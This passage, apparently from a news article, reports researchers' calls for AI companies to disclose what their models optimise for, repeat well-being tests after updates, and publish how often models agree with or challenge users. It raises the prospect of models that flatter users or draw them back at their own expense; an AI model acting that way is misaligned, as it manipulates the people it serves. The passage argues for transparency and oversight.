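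Outsiders can't tell from such statements what a company's models learn to do. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode optimises for, run the same well-being tests after every major update, and publish how readily each version agrees with users or challenges them. If OpenAI published its return rates alongside follow-up survey results, people could see whether a new version brought users back more often but left more of them with regrets.
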